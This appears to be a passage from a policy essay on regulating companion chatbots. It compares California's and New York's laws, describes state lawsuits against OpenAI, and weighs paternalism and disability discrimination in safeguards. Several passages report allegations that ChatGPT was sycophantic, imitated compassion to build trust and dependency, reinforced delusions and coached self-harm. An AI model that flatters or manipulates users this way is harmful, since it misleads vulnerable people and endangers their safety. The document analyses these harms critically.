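Article 5(1)(a), which bans harmful manipulation and deception, protects everyone and may be more useful to the programmer, but it would be difficult to apply to a model that learned to flatter people as a side effect of training. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report produced with the European consumer organisation BEUC, finds EU law promising in principle but of limited practical use against designs that cause dependency, partly because it is very unclear which practices Article 5 covers.

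### California and New York

New York and California have laws on companion chatbots that protect different people. New York's law took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, in January 2026.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots it covers | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations | Those designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue |
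| Main exceptions | Chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity | Systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help |
| Protection for all users | A notice that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person could think it human, and a procedure for suicidal users | A notice that the chatbot is not human, at the start and every three hours, and a procedure for suicidal users |
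| Extra protection for minors | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexual content | None |

California's law probably covers ChatGPT, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do. ChatGPT can remember users and keep them company, and few people would say it is used only for productivity. New York's law depends more on what the designers intended. OpenAI could argue that it designed and marketed ChatGPT mainly as a tool, and that ChatGPT doesn't ask unprompted questions about people's feelings. That argument would be weaker for a version with a warm personality and a long memory. To avoid both laws, a company would have to change what its chatbot does, not just its advertising.

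Neither law does much about compulsive use. California requires break reminders only for users the company knows are minors, so the undergraduate would not get one. New York's notice reaches adults, but it only tells them they are talking to a machine, which most already know. A student who talks to a chatbot from ten until half past midnight would not reach either law's three-hour mark. An earlier version of California's bill would have required companies to prevent unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

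### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have gone further than these laws by using older ones. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They rely mainly on consumer protection law but also accuse the company of creating a public nuisance (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). The states coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages.

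The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it. They allege that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some people to harm themselves or others. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. But most of the harms in the complaints are physical, such as suicide and violence. The complaints mention dependence mainly to help explain how people came to trust bad advice.

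Levy (2026) reports OpenAI's reply in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The company said that it has built protections for teenagers that many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wants rules for the whole industry, not one company. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it.

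The average is reassuring about most teenagers but provides little information about the few who are in trouble. If 1% of teenagers spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent 12 minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

In court, OpenAI may argue that the people who came to harm were already in crisis before they opened ChatGPT. The research partly supports this, since distress seems to come before dependence more often than after it. But a product can make an existing problem worse, and the states may not need to settle the question. Their main claim is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it knew otherwise, so a jury could decide that the company misled parents without also deciding how many children became dependent.

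These suits are part of a longer series. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT's design fosters addictive behaviour, according to *Florida files first in the nation lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), an announcement by Keller Postman, the firm that represents the state. Later that month, a group of states demanded documents from OpenAI on subjects including user engagement and retention, minors and older people, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). If those records became public, they might show researchers whether the company tested how its design choices affected heavy users.

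Texas sued OpenAI on October 23. Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleges among other things that minors have become addicted to ChatGPT, and he wants a court to make OpenAI block them from using it (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). Paxton was running for the US Senate at the time with support from Elon Musk, whose company makes a rival chatbot. Oregon followed on November 17 with a claim for at least $2.035 billion. Its justice department alleges that ChatGPT's human-like design makes children emotionally dependent on it and that this can harm those who are already vulnerable (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*).

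Texas is asking for the most extreme high-risk strategy, excluding the whole group. This would take ChatGPT away from the nine in ten teenagers who, by OpenAI's account, use it for learning and other practical purposes, and it would not protect adults. Other demands would protect everyone. State attorneys general had earlier written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that they asked the companies to set clear policies on over-agreeable behaviour, do more safety testing, and separate decisions about revenue from decisions about safety. The last request addresses the incentive to prolong conversations, which reminders and teen versions cannot remove.

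### Paternalism

Adults may reasonably ask why a company should have any say in when they go to bed. One answer is asymmetric paternalism. The economist Colin Camerer and colleagues (2003) used this term in defending measures that greatly help people who are making a mistake and hardly burden everyone else. A reminder that it is two in the morning meets this standard, but a compulsory midnight cut-off does not, because it would also stop a programmer with a deadline and a nurse on a night shift.

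Limits that people set for themselves are harder to call paternalistic. Someone whose use is compulsive has, by definition, already tried to cut down, so the company is only helping them do what they decided. The difficulty comes when a doctoral student who set her limit at breakfast wants to remove it at half past ten at night. A sensible compromise is the British rule for gambling, which lets people lower their deposit limit at once but makes them wait 24 hours to raise it. A chatbot company could apply the same rule, so that the student could remove her limit the next day if she still wanted to.

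### Losing help

A more serious objection is that safeguards may take something valuable from people who have little else. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* notes that users report benefits for loneliness and mental health, and that people have also linked these products to suicides and other harms. The widower might find that a less warm model is no company at all. Someone whose disability makes reading or typing difficult may use a chatbot all day to handle letters and forms, and a limit on hours would affect them more than almost anyone else.

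In the invented example, a measure that halved everyone's risk would prevent 7,250 cases of harm. If it also deprived 1% of the unharmed users (9,855 people) of help that mattered to them, whether it was worthwhile would depend on how that loss compared with the harm prevented. Nobody has the figures to make that comparison for a real chatbot, because trials rarely measure what people lose when a product changes. Trials should measure these losses, especially because most research on loneliness measures averages, and the average user has friends to turn to for support.

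This objection counts against strong measures more than general ones. The widower loses nothing if a company turns off unprompted notifications or removes a guilt-inducing farewell message. The objection also suggests that companies should warn people before changing a chatbot's manner and let them undo the change when they have a reason to.

### Discrimination

If a company tried to protect people with OCD or depression by giving them a restricted version of its chatbot, most of them would lose something for no benefit. Even in the example, where the risk group is ten times as likely to come to harm, 90% of its members never do, so to protect 5,000 people the company would also restrict 45,000 who would have been fine. It would also have to ask for diagnoses or guess them from conversations. People who expected to lose access would have a good reason to hide a diagnosis from the chatbot,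 and perhaps from their doctor.

Restricting users because of a disability could also be illegal. In Britain, for example, the Equality Act 2010 generally forbids service providers to treat someone unfavourably because of something connected with their disability, unless the treatment is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A company would struggle to show that a restriction was proportionate if it could have used a lighter measure or waited for signs of trouble. Companies can comply with the EU's ban on exploiting disability by removing the exploitative feature for everyone, so the ban does not require them to exclude disabled people.

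It is fairer to base safeguards on people's behavior than on their conditions. A chatbot can respond differently to the tenth version of the same question without any record of whether the user has OCD, and it can mention the time to anyone still typing at 3 a.m. The company could also offer stricter settings to all users without asking why they want them. A therapist could then suggest those settings to a man who keeps asking the chatbot about door handles, and the company wouldn't need to learn his diagnosis.
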